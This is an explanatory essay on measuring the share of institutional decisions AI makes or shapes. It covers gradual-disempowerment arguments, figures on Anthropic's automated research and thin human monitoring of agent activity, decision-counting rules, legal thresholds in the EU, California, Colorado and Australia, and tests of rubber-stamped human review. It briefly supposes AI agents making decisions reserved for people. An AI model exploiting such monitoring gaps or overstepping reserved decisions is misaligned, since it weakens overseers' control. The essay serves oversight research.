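# Measuring and disclosing how many institutional decisions are delegated to AI

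## What is proposed, and why anyone would want the figure

Companies and public bodies increasingly let AI systems make decisions that their own staff used to make, or prepare them so fully that the person who signs has little left to do. Both count as *delegation*. Since early 2025, several groups of researchers have proposed measuring how far delegation has gone. The simplest measure is a *decision share*, the fraction of a stated set of decisions that AI makes or shapes, under a stated counting rule. Some also want institutions to report such measures to a government or the public.

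The AI company Anthropic is a convenient example because it publishes figures about itself. From outside, it looks like any company run by people. It sells access to its Claude models, issues safety policies, and in November 2026 was preparing to sell shares to the public. Senior staff still make the most consequential decisions, such as whether to release a model, but AI systems now do much of the work. Anthropic writes in *When AI builds itself* that it is delegating "a growing share of AI development" to AI systems. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (Pistillo, Mengesha and colleagues, 2026), a report from the safety organisation Apollo Research, collects the company's figures. Claude "led" 26% of Anthropic's AI research and development in August 2026, up from under 1% in February. About 30,000 AI agents were doing research and engineering there at any one time. The company's automated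 monitors flag roughly 100,000 records of agent activity a week, and staff read about 50 of them. Pistillo and colleagues estimate that agents produce 50 to 100 million records a week, so dedicated safety review by a person covers at most one record in a million.

"Leads" means that Claude completes most of a task from a general request while people supervise, correct and approve. The 26% is therefore a share of work, and nobody has published the corresponding share of decisions. Anthropic also says that Claude works fully autonomously in no part of the research it measured, and Pistillo and colleagues rank decision-making as the least advanced part of the handover. An AI developer is also an extreme case, and a hospital or a tax office will probably look quite different. Still, a customer who dealt with Anthropic in both February and August could not have noticed the change.

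### The argument from gradual disempowerment

The main reason for wanting a figure comes from *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025). The title refers to humans slowly losing influence over the economy, culture and the state as AI replaces their participation, without a sudden takeover.

The argument starts with why institutions serve people at all, however imperfectly. They do so partly because people deliberately influence them by voting, striking, boycotting and choosing what to buy. Kulveit and colleagues put more weight on a less visible reason, that institutions have always needed people. Firms need workers, and they need customers who have earned wages. In the United States, payments for labour have stayed near 60% of gross domestic product (GDP) for over a century, and consumer spending is about 70%. States need taxpayers, soldiers and clerks, and so have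 had reason to educate them and grant them some political voice. This dependence also gives individuals some influence, since a soldier can refuse an order and an official can apply a harsh rule gently.

Earlier machines took over narrow tasks and left people to move into more complex ones. AI may compete with people across nearly all cognitive work, including deciding which task to do next. A firm that insists on close human oversight will then be slower than a rival that does not, and states face similar pressure from other states. As institutions replace people with AI, people's deliberate means of controlling those institutions also weaken. A strike, for example, has little force against an employer that can use AI labour instead. One cited precedent is the *rentier state*, whose government lives on oil or similar revenue, depends less on taxing its citizens, and can more easily ignore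 them.

Visible harm may come late in this process or not at all. Kulveit and colleagues describe a stage of "relative disempowerment" in which GDP rises and people grow richer from capital or state payments, while their part in economic decisions shrinks. In government, the same stage could bring less crime, less petty corruption and better services. Elections continue and ministers still sign laws, but the ministers ask AI systems what to pass, how to word it and what the existing law is. Someone who monitored only prosperity and public services would find nothing wrong, and by the time those declined, people might have lost the means to correct course. If this account is right, monitoring needs to track human influence directly.

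One objection is that institutions correct each other. If people lose their wages to AI, the state can tax AI profits and pay them. Kulveit and colleagues answer that this moves the problem elsewhere, because citizens would come to depend on a state that no longer depended on them. Their answer shows that redistribution is risky, not that it would fail. Norway has drawn large oil revenues for decades and remained a democracy, so a state's need for its citizens' taxes can be only one of the things that keep it responsive. More broadly, Kulveit and colleagues argue from historical comparison and incentives. They give no example of an institution that AI has already drawn away from the people it serves, and they say that the process *could* end in catastrophe, not that it will. This uncertainty is a reason to measure, because data could help settle whether delegation is rising and whether people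 lose anything when it does.

### What Kulveit and colleagues would measure

Their economic proposals are the most specific:

- **AI's share of GDP, as a category of its own.** Economists usually divide national income between labour and capital. When a firm replaces an accountant with an AI service, the accountant's wage leaves the labour column, and the payment for the service ends up largely in the capital column beside the rent on warehouses. A separate entry would make the replacement visible.
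- **The fraction of major corporate decisions made primarily by AI.** This is the nearest thing in the paper to a decision share. The authors define neither "major" nor "primarily".
- **The scale of unsupervised AI spending**, meaning money that AI systems commit without a person overseeing the purchase.
- **Patterns in the distribution of wealth** between industries that rely heavily on AI and industries that rely on people.

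The proposed political indicators include how complex legislation becomes, as a rough sign of whether people can still understand it. Others are the role of AI in legal processes, policy-making and the security services, and how well traditional democratic mechanisms still influence outcomes. The cultural indicators would measure how much widely consumed content people create, and how common and how deep relationships between people and AI systems become. Further indicators would span several areas, such as AI's part in lobbying, because influence in one area can be used to gain influence in another.

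Some measures on this list are more useful than others. AI's share of GDP could rise while people still made every important decision, if AI mostly did routine processing. It could also stay small while AI made many decisions, because approving a loan takes very little computing. Legislation was growing more complex long before language models were used to draft it, so its complexity is not a clear sign of AI use. The fraction of major decisions delegated to AI is the most relevant to the argument, but it is also the hardest to collect, because no statistical office has a list of major corporate decisions.

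Kulveit and colleagues admit that for many of these systems, researchers lack external reference points for judging how well the system serves people. To check whether a culture serves human preferences, for example, a researcher needs some record of those preferences that the culture has not already shaped, and such a record may not exist. A decision share avoids this problem only because it measures something narrower, which is how much people take part in decisions and not whether the results suit them.

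The paper ends its discussion of measurement with three unanswered questions: how to distinguish AI that usefully extends human abilities from AI that displaces human influence, where the thresholds are beyond which human influence is critically compromised, and how to measure whether an intervention works. All three bear on disclosure. Without an answer to the first, a rising share of decisions delegated to AI could mean that staff are getting more done or that they have lost their influence. Benjamin Boudreaux, a policy researcher who studies the loss of human influence, says in RAND's *Will We Know If AI Takes Over?* (2026) that in many ways his own agency has grown with AI, because he can now build software he could not build before. The second question makes a reporting rule harder to draft, because nobody can currently show that 20% is harmless and 40% is not. A legislator who picks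 a number today must defend it on grounds of convenience or caution.

Later work has extended parts of this agenda. *A Formal Model of How Artificial Intelligence Erodes Human Agency* (Moon and Boudreaux, 2026) notes that no widely accepted metrics exist and proposes some, based on which groups of people and AI systems can together settle a decision. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan and co-authors, March 2026) examines the automation of research at AI developers. In December 2025 the investor advisory committee of the US Securities and Exchange Commission, the federal regulator of share markets, recommended that listed companies disclose more about their use of AI.

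### Early warning, accountability and investment

These proposals serve different readers, and a figure that suits one of them may be nearly useless to another.

Under the disempowerment argument, the figure would serve as an early warning. Boudreaux worries that each decision to delegate may make perfect sense, while thousands or millions of them together leave no person really deciding anything. He would track changes in how often people override an AI recommendation, how much time they have to decide, and whether a system handles one task or many. For this purpose, the direction matters more than the exact level. A figure that was ten points too high every year would still show a rise, provided the method stayed the same and covered enough institutions. The underlying data could even stay confidential, with a statistical office publishing only the totals. RAND researchers are also developing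 "agency audits", which governments, companies or researchers could use to assess how each new AI model might affect human decision-making.

People affected by a decision need different information. Someone who has lost a benefit or failed to get a loan learns almost nothing from hearing that AI decided 30% of the agency's cases. They need to know whether AI decided their own case, what data the system used, and who can reverse the decision. *Algorithmic Opacity as a Principal-Agent Problem* (2026) argues for disclosure on these grounds. It focuses on the procedures behind a decision and the *proxies*, the measurable stand-ins that a system uses for the quality it is supposed to judge. Disclosing them exposes bias and lets people challenge the basis of a wrong decision. An institution-wide share could help a journalist or an ombudsman choose where to look, but the person with the complaint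 needs a breakdown by type of decision, and then an explanation.

Investors want to know how delegation affects profit and risk. Anthropic made a disclosure of this kind in its registration statement, the document a company files in the United States before it sells shares to the public. Cotra (2026) reports in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* that the company told investors it "may imminently meet" its own threshold for dramatic acceleration due to AI. Under the company's policy, that means overall progress in AI capabilities at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much to research, with the automation of research as a plausible cause. Cotra thinks the company has already crossed this threshold, based on an outside assessment by METR, the evaluation nonprofit where she works. She took no part in the assessment. Either way, investors learn how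 fast AI is progressing but little about who makes the decisions. The filing also mentions that Anthropic is considering requiring human approval for certain decisions but, according to Pistillo and colleagues, does not name them.

The three aims can require different information, as an imaginary bank shows. Its AI system blocks two million suspicious card payments a year, and its credit committee decides 400 large loans. If every decision counts equally, AI makes more than 99.9% of them. A customer with a blocked card cares about the blocks and how to undo one. A shareholder cares mostly about the loans, because they may account for most of the money at risk. A researcher looking for early signs of disempowerment would want to know whether the committee still forms its own view, which the percentage doesn't show. Companies also have conflicting incentives, because a high share can look like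 efficiency to investors, but a company facing a worried regulator would rather report a low one.

### Proposals since mid-2026, and the duties that exist

The newest proposals deal almost entirely with AI developers. Pistillo and colleagues want the US Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence to draw up a reporting standard, which would replace the voluntary disclosures that companies now make using their own metrics. They deliberately avoid a single number because an average can hide a line of research that AI runs from start to finish when people remain slightly involved in most of the other work. Companies would instead report how autonomously AI works in each category of task and flag any line of research in which AI leads every task. They would also list the decisions they reserve for people and describe any case in which an AI agent made one anyway.

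California moved in a similar direction on 18 November 2026. The recommendations in Governor of California's *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026) include transparency into automated AI research. CalMatters' *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases* describes one that would make developers disclose how much computing they use to automate AI development. A company could use a lot of computing this way while people kept every important decision. The recommendations are a blueprint for legislation, and lawmakers could not introduce bills before 7 December.

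At least one developer, OpenAI, supports a duty of this sort. Its *Research acceleration* says AI labs should have to track and publicly report signs that AI is speeding up its own development. *How Should the US Prepare for Increasingly Automated AI R&D*, from the US think tank IFP, relies on thresholds, but crossing one would lead to incentives for companies to shift resources towards safety work or wider use of AI, rather than to disclosure.

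The duties already in force are narrower. According to the California Assembly's summary, the state's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act requires large developers to publish and follow a framework for handling specified high-risk situations. The Act also provides for reports to the state on catastrophic risk from a developer's internal use of its own models, and exempts those reports from the public records law. New York has a similar law, and companies that signed the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI have promised safety reports to the EU's AI Office. Pistillo and colleagues find that existing and proposed laws mostly do not require specific information on how much these companies have delegated to AI.

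No rule in force appears to require any institution, AI developer or otherwise, to report the overall share of its decisions that AI makes or shapes. The nearest equivalent among public bodies is the *register*, a published list of the AI systems they use. *Bureaucratic Silences* (2026) examines the Canadian federal government's register and cautions that such an analysis cannot capture undocumented systems, informal workarounds or what frontline staff actually do with the tools. Even a complete list of systems would not be enough to calculate the share, which also requires a count of the decisions each system makes or shapes and of those people make without AI.

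## Deciding what counts as a decision and what part AI played in it

To compute a decision share, an institution first needs a list of its decisions, and it can draw up that list in many ways. The ordinary meaning of "decision" covers refusing a loan, selling a block of shares and adopting an annual budget. It also covers the small choices made by a software agent, an AI system that carries out a task through a long series of its own actions. An agent repairing one program may make a thousand of these choices, such as which file to open and which fix to try first.

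### How splitting and bundling change the share

The measured share of decisions made by AI can change when an office counts its decisions differently, even if nobody's work changes. Suppose an office makes 100 decisions a year and AI makes 20 of them, a share of 20%. If the office starts logging one of the AI-made decisions as 101 separate steps, AI makes 120 of 200 decisions, or 60%. If it instead splits one human decision into 101 steps, AI makes 20 of 200, or 10%. In general, if AI makes A out of N decisions, splitting one AI-made decision into k parts gives a share of (A + k − 1)/(N + k − 1), which approaches 100% as k grows. Splitting a human decision gives A/(N + k − 1), which approaches zero.

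Counting a bundle of decisions as one can hide AI's part in them entirely. For example, a finance ministry's AI system might propose the amounts for 2,400 of the 3,000 lines in a budget. If officials leave those amounts unchanged and parliament adopts the budget in one vote, an auditor who counts votes will find one decision, made by people, while one who counts lines will find that AI shaped 80% of them. An investment fund has the same problem if a manager picks a strategy each morning and software then places 10,000 trades.

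One workable rule is to count a decision only when the institution commits itself to something outside the process, such as paying money, granting or refusing a claim, or issuing an instruction that others must follow. An AI agent's choice of which file to open doesn't count, but deleting a customer's record or buying computing time does. The rule is a convention, and it misses small choices that influence a larger one, but two institutions can apply it and get comparable figures. Institutions need to publish whatever rule they pick and keep it fixed from year to year.

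Even a fixed counting rule can mislead when AI makes decisions that nobody made before. Suppose a lender's staff review 10,000 credit limits once a year, and the lender adds an AI system that adjusts each limit in the other eleven months. The system makes 110,000 new decisions a year, so AI's share rises from zero to 92%, although staff make as many decisions as before. Their annual review probably matters less now, because the system can change a limit a month later, but the percentage greatly exaggerates how much influence they have lost. Publishing the number of human decisions beside the share would show that this number had not fallen.

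### Four ways to fix the denominator

The *denominator* is the full set of decisions against which an institution computes the share. An institution could define it by legal effect and count every decision that changes someone's rights or access to something important. The Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189*, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, already defines "consequential decisions" as those about a person's access to education, employment, housing, financial services, insurance, health care or essential public services, or sometimes about the price and terms. Institutions keep files on many such decisions because the people affected can complain or sue.

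An institution that adopts a legal definition of a decision also adopts its exclusions. Colorado's definition leaves out fraud prevention, so the imaginary bank described earlier would probably exclude all two million of its blocked card payments. It would also exclude its 400 large loans if they went to companies, since the law concerns decisions about individuals. The bank would then be counting only personal loans and account closures.

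Approval steps are easier to count because most large organisations have rules on who must sign what, and their software records each signature. But an organisation that automates a decision often removes the signature too. For example, a council might require a manager to sign all 1,000 of its yearly purchases and use an AI system to pick the supplier in 400 of them, so that AI is involved in 40% of approval steps. If the council comes to trust the system and drops the signature for those 400, only 600 approval steps remain, none of which involve AI. The reported share falls to zero, even though the AI system now picks those 400 suppliers without a manager's approval.

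Weighting decisions by money avoids treating a blocked payment like a large loan. If the bank's blocked payments average $60 and its loans average $5 million, AI handles more than 99.9% of the decisions but only $120 million of the $2.12 billion involved, or about 6%. This weighting works well for purchasing, lending and investment, and it suits the indicator of unsupervised AI spending that Kulveit and colleagues proposed. It works badly for decisions without a price, such as asylum claims, because refusing someone asylum may cost a ministry almost nothing.

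The remaining option is a list of major decisions, named in advance. A company's list might include closing a site, appointing a director and releasing a product. The decisions that Pistillo and colleagues want AI developers to reserve for people would form such a list. If the list has only a dozen entries, one decision changes the percentage delegated to AI by about eight points, so it makes more sense to publish AI's part in each decision than an overall percentage. But a company that writes its own list can leave off whatever it has already delegated.

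The best combination for early warning of lost human influence is probably a regulator's list of named decisions and a count of decisions by legal effect. The list would cover the few decisions that set an institution's direction, and the count would cover the many that affect individuals. Adding the two together would hide changes in the first group because the second is so much larger.

### Six roles for AI

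Once an institution has its list of decisions, it has to say what AI did in each one. AI's possible roles can be roughly ordered, from supplying information to deciding without anyone's approval. The table illustrates each role with the same two examples: a manager choosing among 300 applicants for one job, and officials writing a memo that advises a housing minister on rising rents.

| AI's role | The vacancy | The policy memo |
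|---|---|---|
| Informs | AI summarises the applications. The manager reads them all and chooses. | AI collects rent data and answers questions. Officials write the memo. |
| Drafts | AI writes the advertisement and, once the manager has chosen, the letters. | AI writes the text around options and a recommendation that officials supply. |
| Filters options | AI removes 270 applicants. The manager considers the other 30. | AI cuts forty possible measures to three. The minister sees only those. |
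| Recommends | AI ranks the applicants and names the best. The manager chooses. | AI proposes a cap on rent increases, with reasons. The minister chooses. |
| Decides subject to veto | AI offers the job to its top candidate unless the manager objects within two days. | The cap that AI has chosen becomes policy unless the minister objects within a week. |
| Decides alone | AI makes the offer, and the manager learns the result. | AI resets the cap every quarter under a standing delegation. The memo merely tells the minister. |

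The ladder ranks AI's formal roles, but a lower rung can sometimes have more effect than a higher one. For example, an AI summary that omits an applicant's main qualification may decide the outcome, while a manager may ignore an AI recommendation. On the veto rung, AI's influence depends heavily on whether the person with the veto actually examines the choice.

Drafting differs most between the two columns. A rejection letter reports a choice the manager has already made, but a policy memo may be nearly everything the minister reads on the subject. Its wording and the order in which it presents costs and benefits can therefore shape the minister's choice. Kulveit and colleagues describe ministers who ask AI systems how to word a law, and AI's influence on such laws can begin at this low level of involvement.

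Filtering gives an AI system *agenda control*, which is power over which options reach the people who formally decide. Where filtering falls on the ladder also depends on what counts as one decision. If filling the vacancy is one decision, AI filtered the options and a person decided. If each application is a decision, AI alone rejected 270 people and the manager decided about 30, so AI made 90% of the decisions. The rejected applicants would probably find the second description more accurate.

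AI often has several roles in the same decision, for example when one tool filters applications and another writes the letters. The simplest approach is to classify the decision by the highest level of AI involvement and note the others. An average of the levels would mean little, because nobody knows whether the step from drafting to filtering is as large as the step from deciding with a human veto to deciding without one.

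### Where the law already draws a line

Legislators and regulators have set thresholds on this ladder for a different purpose, to settle when someone is entitled to a notice, an explanation or human review.

The oldest line considered here is in Article 22 of the GDPR, the European Union's data protection regulation. It gives people a right not to be subject to a decision based "solely" on automated processing if the decision has legal or similarly significant effects on them. Exceptions apply when a contract requires such a decision, a law authorises it, or the person explicitly consents. Read literally, the right applies only when AI decides alone, so an institution could avoid it by having an employee make the final choice.

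In December 2023, the EU's Court of Justice broadened what counts as an automated decision in a case about the German credit agency SCHUFA. A bank had refused someone a loan after receiving a poor score from the agency. If the score only prepared the way for the bank's decision, the applicant had little protection, because the agency had made no decision and the bank could say that its own was not solely automated. The court held that producing the score is itself an automated decision when the lender "draws strongly" on it, though it set no percentage for "strongly". According to the German court that referred the case, a poor score led to a refusal almost every time. A system that formally only recommends can therefore fall under Article 22, depending on how its users act on the recommendation.

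California's test resembles the literal reading of Article 22 but describes the human's role more fully. The state's privacy regulations set duties, with a compliance date of 1 January 2027, for technology used to replace or "substantially replace" human decision-making. *A view from DC* (Zweifel-Keegan, 2026) explains that this means using the output to make a significant decision without human involvement. According to Taft's *Reminder* (2026), a law firm's note to businesses, involvement requires a reviewer who knows how to interpret the output, analyses it along with any other relevant information, and has authority to change the decision. An employer whose manager meets these conditions can let AI rank every applicant and stay outside the rules.

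Colorado's threshold is much lower. Under Senate Bill 26-189, duties begin when an automated output is used to "materially influence" a consequential decision. The output must be a "non-de minimis factor" (more than a trivial one) and must affect the outcome, for example by ranking people or limiting the options. Bryan Cave Leighton Paisner's *Colorado's Updated AI Law* (2026) stresses that human review of every output creates no general exemption. It adds that an output will usually matter in practice, because an organisation would otherwise have little reason to use the tool. The Act excludes tools used "solely to summarize, organize, translate, draft, route, or present information" for human review.

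Australia draws a line similar to Colorado's but imposes a lighter duty. From 10 December 2026, the Privacy and Other Legislation Amendment Act 2024 requires organisations covered by the country's privacy law to describe certain automated decisions in their privacy policies. The duty applies when a computer program uses personal information to make a decision, or to do something "substantially and directly related" to making one, and the decision could reasonably be expected to significantly affect an individual's rights or interests. Policies must list the kinds of decisions that programs make on their own separately from the kinds to which programs only contribute. This distinguishes two levels of automation, but an organisation can comply without disclosing how many decisions its programs made.

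### The dispute over "materially influence"

Colorado's legislature did not specify how small an AI output's influence on a decision must be to count as de minimis, or too small to matter. In August 2026, the Colorado Department of Law's *Notice of Proposed Rulemaking* (2026) proposed two alternative standards. Under Standard 1, only a factor with a "trifling, trivial, or incidental impact" on the outcome would be de minimis, and a factor would not qualify merely because others mattered more. Standard 2 would let an organisation treat the AI output as de minimis if independent information played a "significantly larger role".

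Suppose a manager sees an applicant's AI score, interviews the applicant for two hours and then makes an offer. The score almost certainly counts under Standard 1. Under Standard 2, the employer can argue that the interview far outweighed it. Byte Back (2026), a law-firm blog, predicted that organisations would avoid the Act more easily under Standard 2.

Under both standards, the department would presume material influence if an output such as a score or ranking concerned the individual, if the decision-maker reviewed it or used it to screen information, and if it was consistent with the outcome. An organisation could rebut the presumption with evidence. Under Standard 1, for example, it could provide a record showing that the decision-maker had reached a judgement before seeing the output. Under Standard 2, rebuttal relied more on evidence that a person with the necessary knowledge and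 authority had independently reviewed other substantial information.

The department's interim draft of 6 October followed Standard 2 and kept the presumption. Mondaq's *Colorado's Interim Draft ADMT Rules* (2026) lists two additions to the evidence, which are whether internal guidance tells staff to treat the output as authoritative and whether the system processes data that the decision-maker could not reasonably review. National Law Review's *Revised Draft Rules for the Colorado ADMT Act and Conversational AI Act* (2026) describes the chosen standard as closer to California's. The presumption was still broad. National Law Review's *Colorado's AI Rules Come Into Focus* (2026) describes an example from the draft in which a tool scores candidates for promotion. The department would presume that the tool influenced the decision even if the manager also interviewed every candidate and read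 their files.

Business groups had wanted a higher threshold from the start. In July, the technology trade association CCIA (2026) complained that Colorado's threshold was significantly lower than California's. Crenshaw (2026), writing for the US Chamber of Commerce, welcomed Standard 2 but asked the department to remove the condition that the output be "consistent with the outcome", which the Chamber said "conflates correlation with causation". It argued that a trained reviewer who independently reached the same conclusion as the tool would trigger the presumption, and that this would happen more often the more accurate the tool was. The Chamber proposed relying instead on the reviewer's authority, expertise and independent examination. It also wanted the rules to exclude tools that apply fixed criteria set by people.

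The logical point is sound, because if a manager who never saw the system's output would still match it for 90% of applicants, then 90% agreement is no evidence that the system influenced the manager. But only the employer can show how its manager reached a decision, and a presumption gives it a reason to keep that evidence. The Chamber's alternative also has a weakness, since an employer could document that a manager had authority and looked at other information even when the score made the difference.

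At the department's hearing on 26 October, some speakers again wanted the test to depend on reliance on the tool, while others defended the presumption, according to Legal 500's *Colorado ADMT Rulemaking Hearing Highlights Key Areas Of Debate* (2026). EPIC, a privacy organisation, was among the groups that called for stronger rules.

Colorado adopted final rules in the second half of November. Barnes & Thornburg's *Colorado's New AI Hiring Law Creates Significant Compliance Considerations For Employers* (2026) explains that under these rules an output may materially influence a decision when the person responsible reviews it, when someone uses it to filter or narrow the information considered, or when the organisation uses it to decide without meaningful human involvement. The list does not include a match between output and outcome, but this is a law firm's summary, and the rules themselves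 may still contain that condition. PYMNTS's *Colorado's AI Rules Reach Loan Servicing and Debt Collection* reports that the rules expressly cover both activities.

Enforcement may come later than the January start date. Moore & Van Allen's *Colorado ADMT Act Update* (2026) describes the remaining formal steps, including an opinion from the attorney general and publication. The AI company xAI is also challenging the law in federal court and has 28 days after the rules are adopted to seek an injunction. The attorney general cannot act on violations that occur earlier than 14 days after the court rules on that request, under a court order described in Legal 500's *Automated Decisions* (2026).

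The dispute also affects measurement. If an employer makes 1,000 hiring decisions with AI scores in view and 900 match the score, its share under the October presumption would start at 90%. The share would then fall with each case the employer could rebut with evidence, so it could drop sharply simply because managers began to keep better notes.

### Which decisions the tests cover

The next table applies the tests to the vacancy with 300 applicants. It treats each application as a separate decision and assumes that courts would extend the SCHUFA ruling from credit scores to hiring tools. The entries for California and Colorado are predictions, since the duties do not begin until January.

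| Test | Informs or drafts | Filters options | Recommends | Decides subject to veto | Decides alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GDPR, "solely", read literally | No | Yes, for the 270 rejected | No | If nobody reviews the choice | Yes |
| GDPR after SCHUFA | No | Yes, for the 270 rejected | If the manager draws strongly on it | Probably | Yes |
| California, "substantially replace" | No | Yes, for the 270 rejected | Only if the manager's review falls short | Only if the manager's review falls short | Yes |
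| Colorado, "materially influence" | No, if the tool does nothing more | Usually | Usually | Usually | Yes |
| Australia, "substantially and directly related" | Probably not | Yes | Probably | Yes | Yes |

The same table for the policy memo would have "no" in every cell, because a rent cap applies to everyone in the market and each of these tests requires a decision about an individual, usually one that involves that person's data. An AI system could choose a company's strategy, write a bill or divide a national budget without triggering any of the tests. Kulveit and colleagues worry about such decisions at least as much as about loans and job applications.

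Public bodies can fall outside these rules even for individual decisions. Colorado's Act lists essential government services among the areas it covers, but according to Mondaq, the department wrote in its cover letter of 6 October that the Act does not apply to state and local governments. The department only encourages them to comply voluntarily when they provide essential services. California's rules apply to businesses above certain sizes. The GDPR and the Australian duty cover many public bodies.

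The tests are also too broad in one respect, because they apply to automation in general. A program that applies a fixed income limit to benefit claims can fall under Article 22 or the Australian duty even if it uses no AI. A country that counted all the decisions under these laws would include those made with decades-old software as well as those made with new language models. To isolate AI's share, it would need to record the kind of system involved in each decision.

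The paperwork would also give an incomplete count, because the Colorado Act requires a description of the technology's role only after an adverse outcome. The department's August draft, *Automated Decision-Making Technology & Conversational Artificial Intelligence Service Rules* (2026), gives the example of telling a rejected applicant that an automated score carried the same weight as the interviewers' scores. Classifying decisions by AI's role requires this sort of detail, but successful applicants get no such notice. A researcher who collected every notice would therefore learn very little about AI's part in approvals.

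A government that wanted figures on AI's part in strategy, lawmaking and budgets would therefore have to write its own list of decisions. The list would also need to include drafting, which Colorado leaves out, because a ministry can let AI write its memos long before it lets AI choose its policies.

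## Testing whether human approval is real

When an organisation says that AI only recommends and a person decides, it is describing a procedure that its staff may not follow. The UK's data protection regulator, the ICO, examined how employers use automated recruitment tools and reported in *Meaningful human involvement* that most of them thought the tools merely supported their decisions. Hiring managers saw each candidate's suitability score on a dashboard and selected by hand who went through. But the ICO frequently saw evidence that managers were unlikely to look at the scores or answers of low-scoring candidates. It gives the example of a tool that marks candidates red, amber or green. The manager is trained to review everyone, but concentrates on the greens, reads some of the ambers and glances at the reds before rejecting them.

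That glance is *rubber-stamping*, approving what an AI system proposed without really checking it. The ICO treats the red candidates' rejections as solely automated even though a person clicked the button. If the tool marked 200 of 300 applicants red, the employer's records would show 300 human decisions, but the ICO would accept at most 100 of them as human. An *effective share* is a decision share that also counts some or all rubber-stamped decisions. To compute it, an institution needs evidence of what its reviewers do.

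### Time spent on each case

Review time is the easiest evidence to collect, because case-handling software usually records when a reviewer opens and closes a file. It was also central to the best-known case of mass approval, which the news organisation ProPublica reported in 2023. The US health insurer Cigna had used an algorithm called PxDx to deny claims. Bloomberg Government's *AI, Algorithm-Based Health Insurer Denials Pose New Legal Threat* reports that more than 300,000 requests for payment were denied over two months in 2022, with doctors spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each. At that speed, all 300,000 would have taken about 100 hours. According to Courthouse News, ProPublica also reported that one doctor denied as many as 60,000 claims in a month, which would have taken her about 20 hours at the same speed.

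Patients sued the same year. Their *Third Amended Complaint* (2024) alleges that Cigna let its doctors "sign off on the denials in batches" while its policies promised that a medical director would determine medical necessity. InsuranceNewsNet's *Cigna says 4th lawsuit still shows no evidence of improper claim denials* reports that Cigna called ProPublica's article "misleading and inflammatory" and said the lawsuits misunderstood how PxDx works and when the company uses it. At the end of March 2025, a federal judge in California let part of the proposed class action proceed, without deciding whether the allegations were true. He dismissed the claims for denied benefits but allowed the plaintiffs to amend them, according to Bloomberg Government's *Cigna Automated Claims Denial Lawsuit Gets Court’s Go-Ahead* (2025). He also found that three of the six named plaintiffs, whose claims Cigna said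 the algorithm never evaluated, lacked standing on some counts.

A good result on this test is a review time long enough to read the file, and longer for harder cases. A bad result is a time too short for anyone to have read it, which can show that no review took place. A long time doesn't prove that someone reviewed the file, since a reviewer may leave it open while doing something else. If an employer sets a minimum of two minutes, some staff will simply wait two minutes. A quick review can also be legitimate, for example when the only question is whether someone has submitted the same invoice twice.

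Average review times can hide approvals made too quickly for the reviewer to have read the case. A reviewer who approves 99 cases in one second each and spends 20 minutes on the hundredth averages 13 seconds per case, although no case took about that long. An institution should instead report the share of cases reviewed in less time than it would plausibly take to read them.

### How often reviewers disagree with the system

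Boudreaux of RAND would track warning signs including the *override rate*, which is how often people reject or change an AI system's recommendations. The rate can be misleading, both when it is near zero, which looks bad, and when it is moderate, which looks like evidence of independent judgement.

Suppose two offices each handle 1,000 cases and override the system in ten. In one office the system made ten mistakes and the reviewers caught them all. In the other it made 200 mistakes and the reviewers caught ten. Both offices report an override rate of 1%. In general, if the system is wrong in a fraction e of cases, reviewers catch a fraction d of those errors, and they wrongly overturn a fraction f of its correct recommendations, the override rate is

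ed + (1 − e)f.

The override rate alone is not enough to calculate d, the figure that shows rubber-stamping. A high override rate isn't reassuring either, because it can come from reviewers who often replace correct recommendations with their own mistakes.

A falling rate is also ambiguous, because reviewers have fewer errors to correct as a system improves, but they may also stop looking for them. *First, do NOHARM* (2025), a study of AI advice to doctors, notes that high accuracy can increase the risk that people accept the remaining errors without noticing them. Rates can also reverse. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) cites a 2018 study of Kentucky judges who adjusted to the recommendations of a tool that scored defendants' risk, then gradually returned to their earlier habits. A figure from the first months would have exaggerated the tool's lasting influence.

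The design of the task also matters. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes a randomised experiment in which 2,784 people labelled data with AI suggestions. They were less likely to correct a wrong suggestion when doing so took extra effort, or when they viewed AI more favourably. Many offices require written reasons only from staff who disagree with the system, which probably lowers the override rate whatever the quality of the recommendations. Asking for a short reason whether staff agree or disagree would remove that bias, though it would slow everyone down.

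### Planted errors

A tester can measure d directly by inserting cases with recommendations known to be wrong and counting how many the reviewers catch. The two offices above have identical override rates, but reviewers might catch 48 of 50 planted errors in one and 3 of 50 in the other. The tester should also include correct recommendations, because a reviewer who rejects everything would otherwise score perfectly. If the test runs during real work, someone must withdraw the planted cases before they affect anybody.

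NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong* describes a trial that ran a version of this test on 44 physicians who had completed a 20-hour course on AI. Each worked through six fictitious cases and could consult ChatGPT. The trial randomly assigned them to receive either error-free suggestions or suggestions with deliberate, clinically significant errors. About 70% of participants consulted the AI. According to the health newsletter writer Patel, the group with error-free advice scored 84.9% on diagnostic reasoning, and the group with flawed advice scored 14 percentage points lower. The gap in the accuracy of the leading diagnosis was 18.3 points.

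The trial is small, and its main result is a composite score rather than a count of the errors that physicians caught. Both groups had AI advice, so the gap between their scores combines the harm from wrong suggestions with the help from correct ones. Doctors without any AI might have scored somewhere in between. Even so, these physicians had taken a course and were completely free to ignore the AI, and this did not protect them from its errors.

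A larger trial looks much more reassuring. *A Clinically Validated Foundation Model for Comprehensive Lung Pathology Interpretation* (2026) tested each pathologist both with and without an AI model, in a randomised crossover design. Accuracy improved more often than it fell with AI assistance. It fell in 32 observations (0.6%), and only 12 of those (0.2% of the total) met a strict definition of harm from adopting a wrong AI answer.

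These percentages cover all the AI-assisted observations, however, including those in which the model was right. They suggest that the model did little harm overall, which a hospital needs to know when deciding whether to use it. But testing whether the pathologists' approval is real requires knowing how often they caught the model when it was wrong. The figures imply a total of roughly 5,000 observations. If the model had been wrong in 1% of them, the 12 harmful adoptions would amount to more than a fifth of its errors, compared with about 2% if it had been wrong in 10%.

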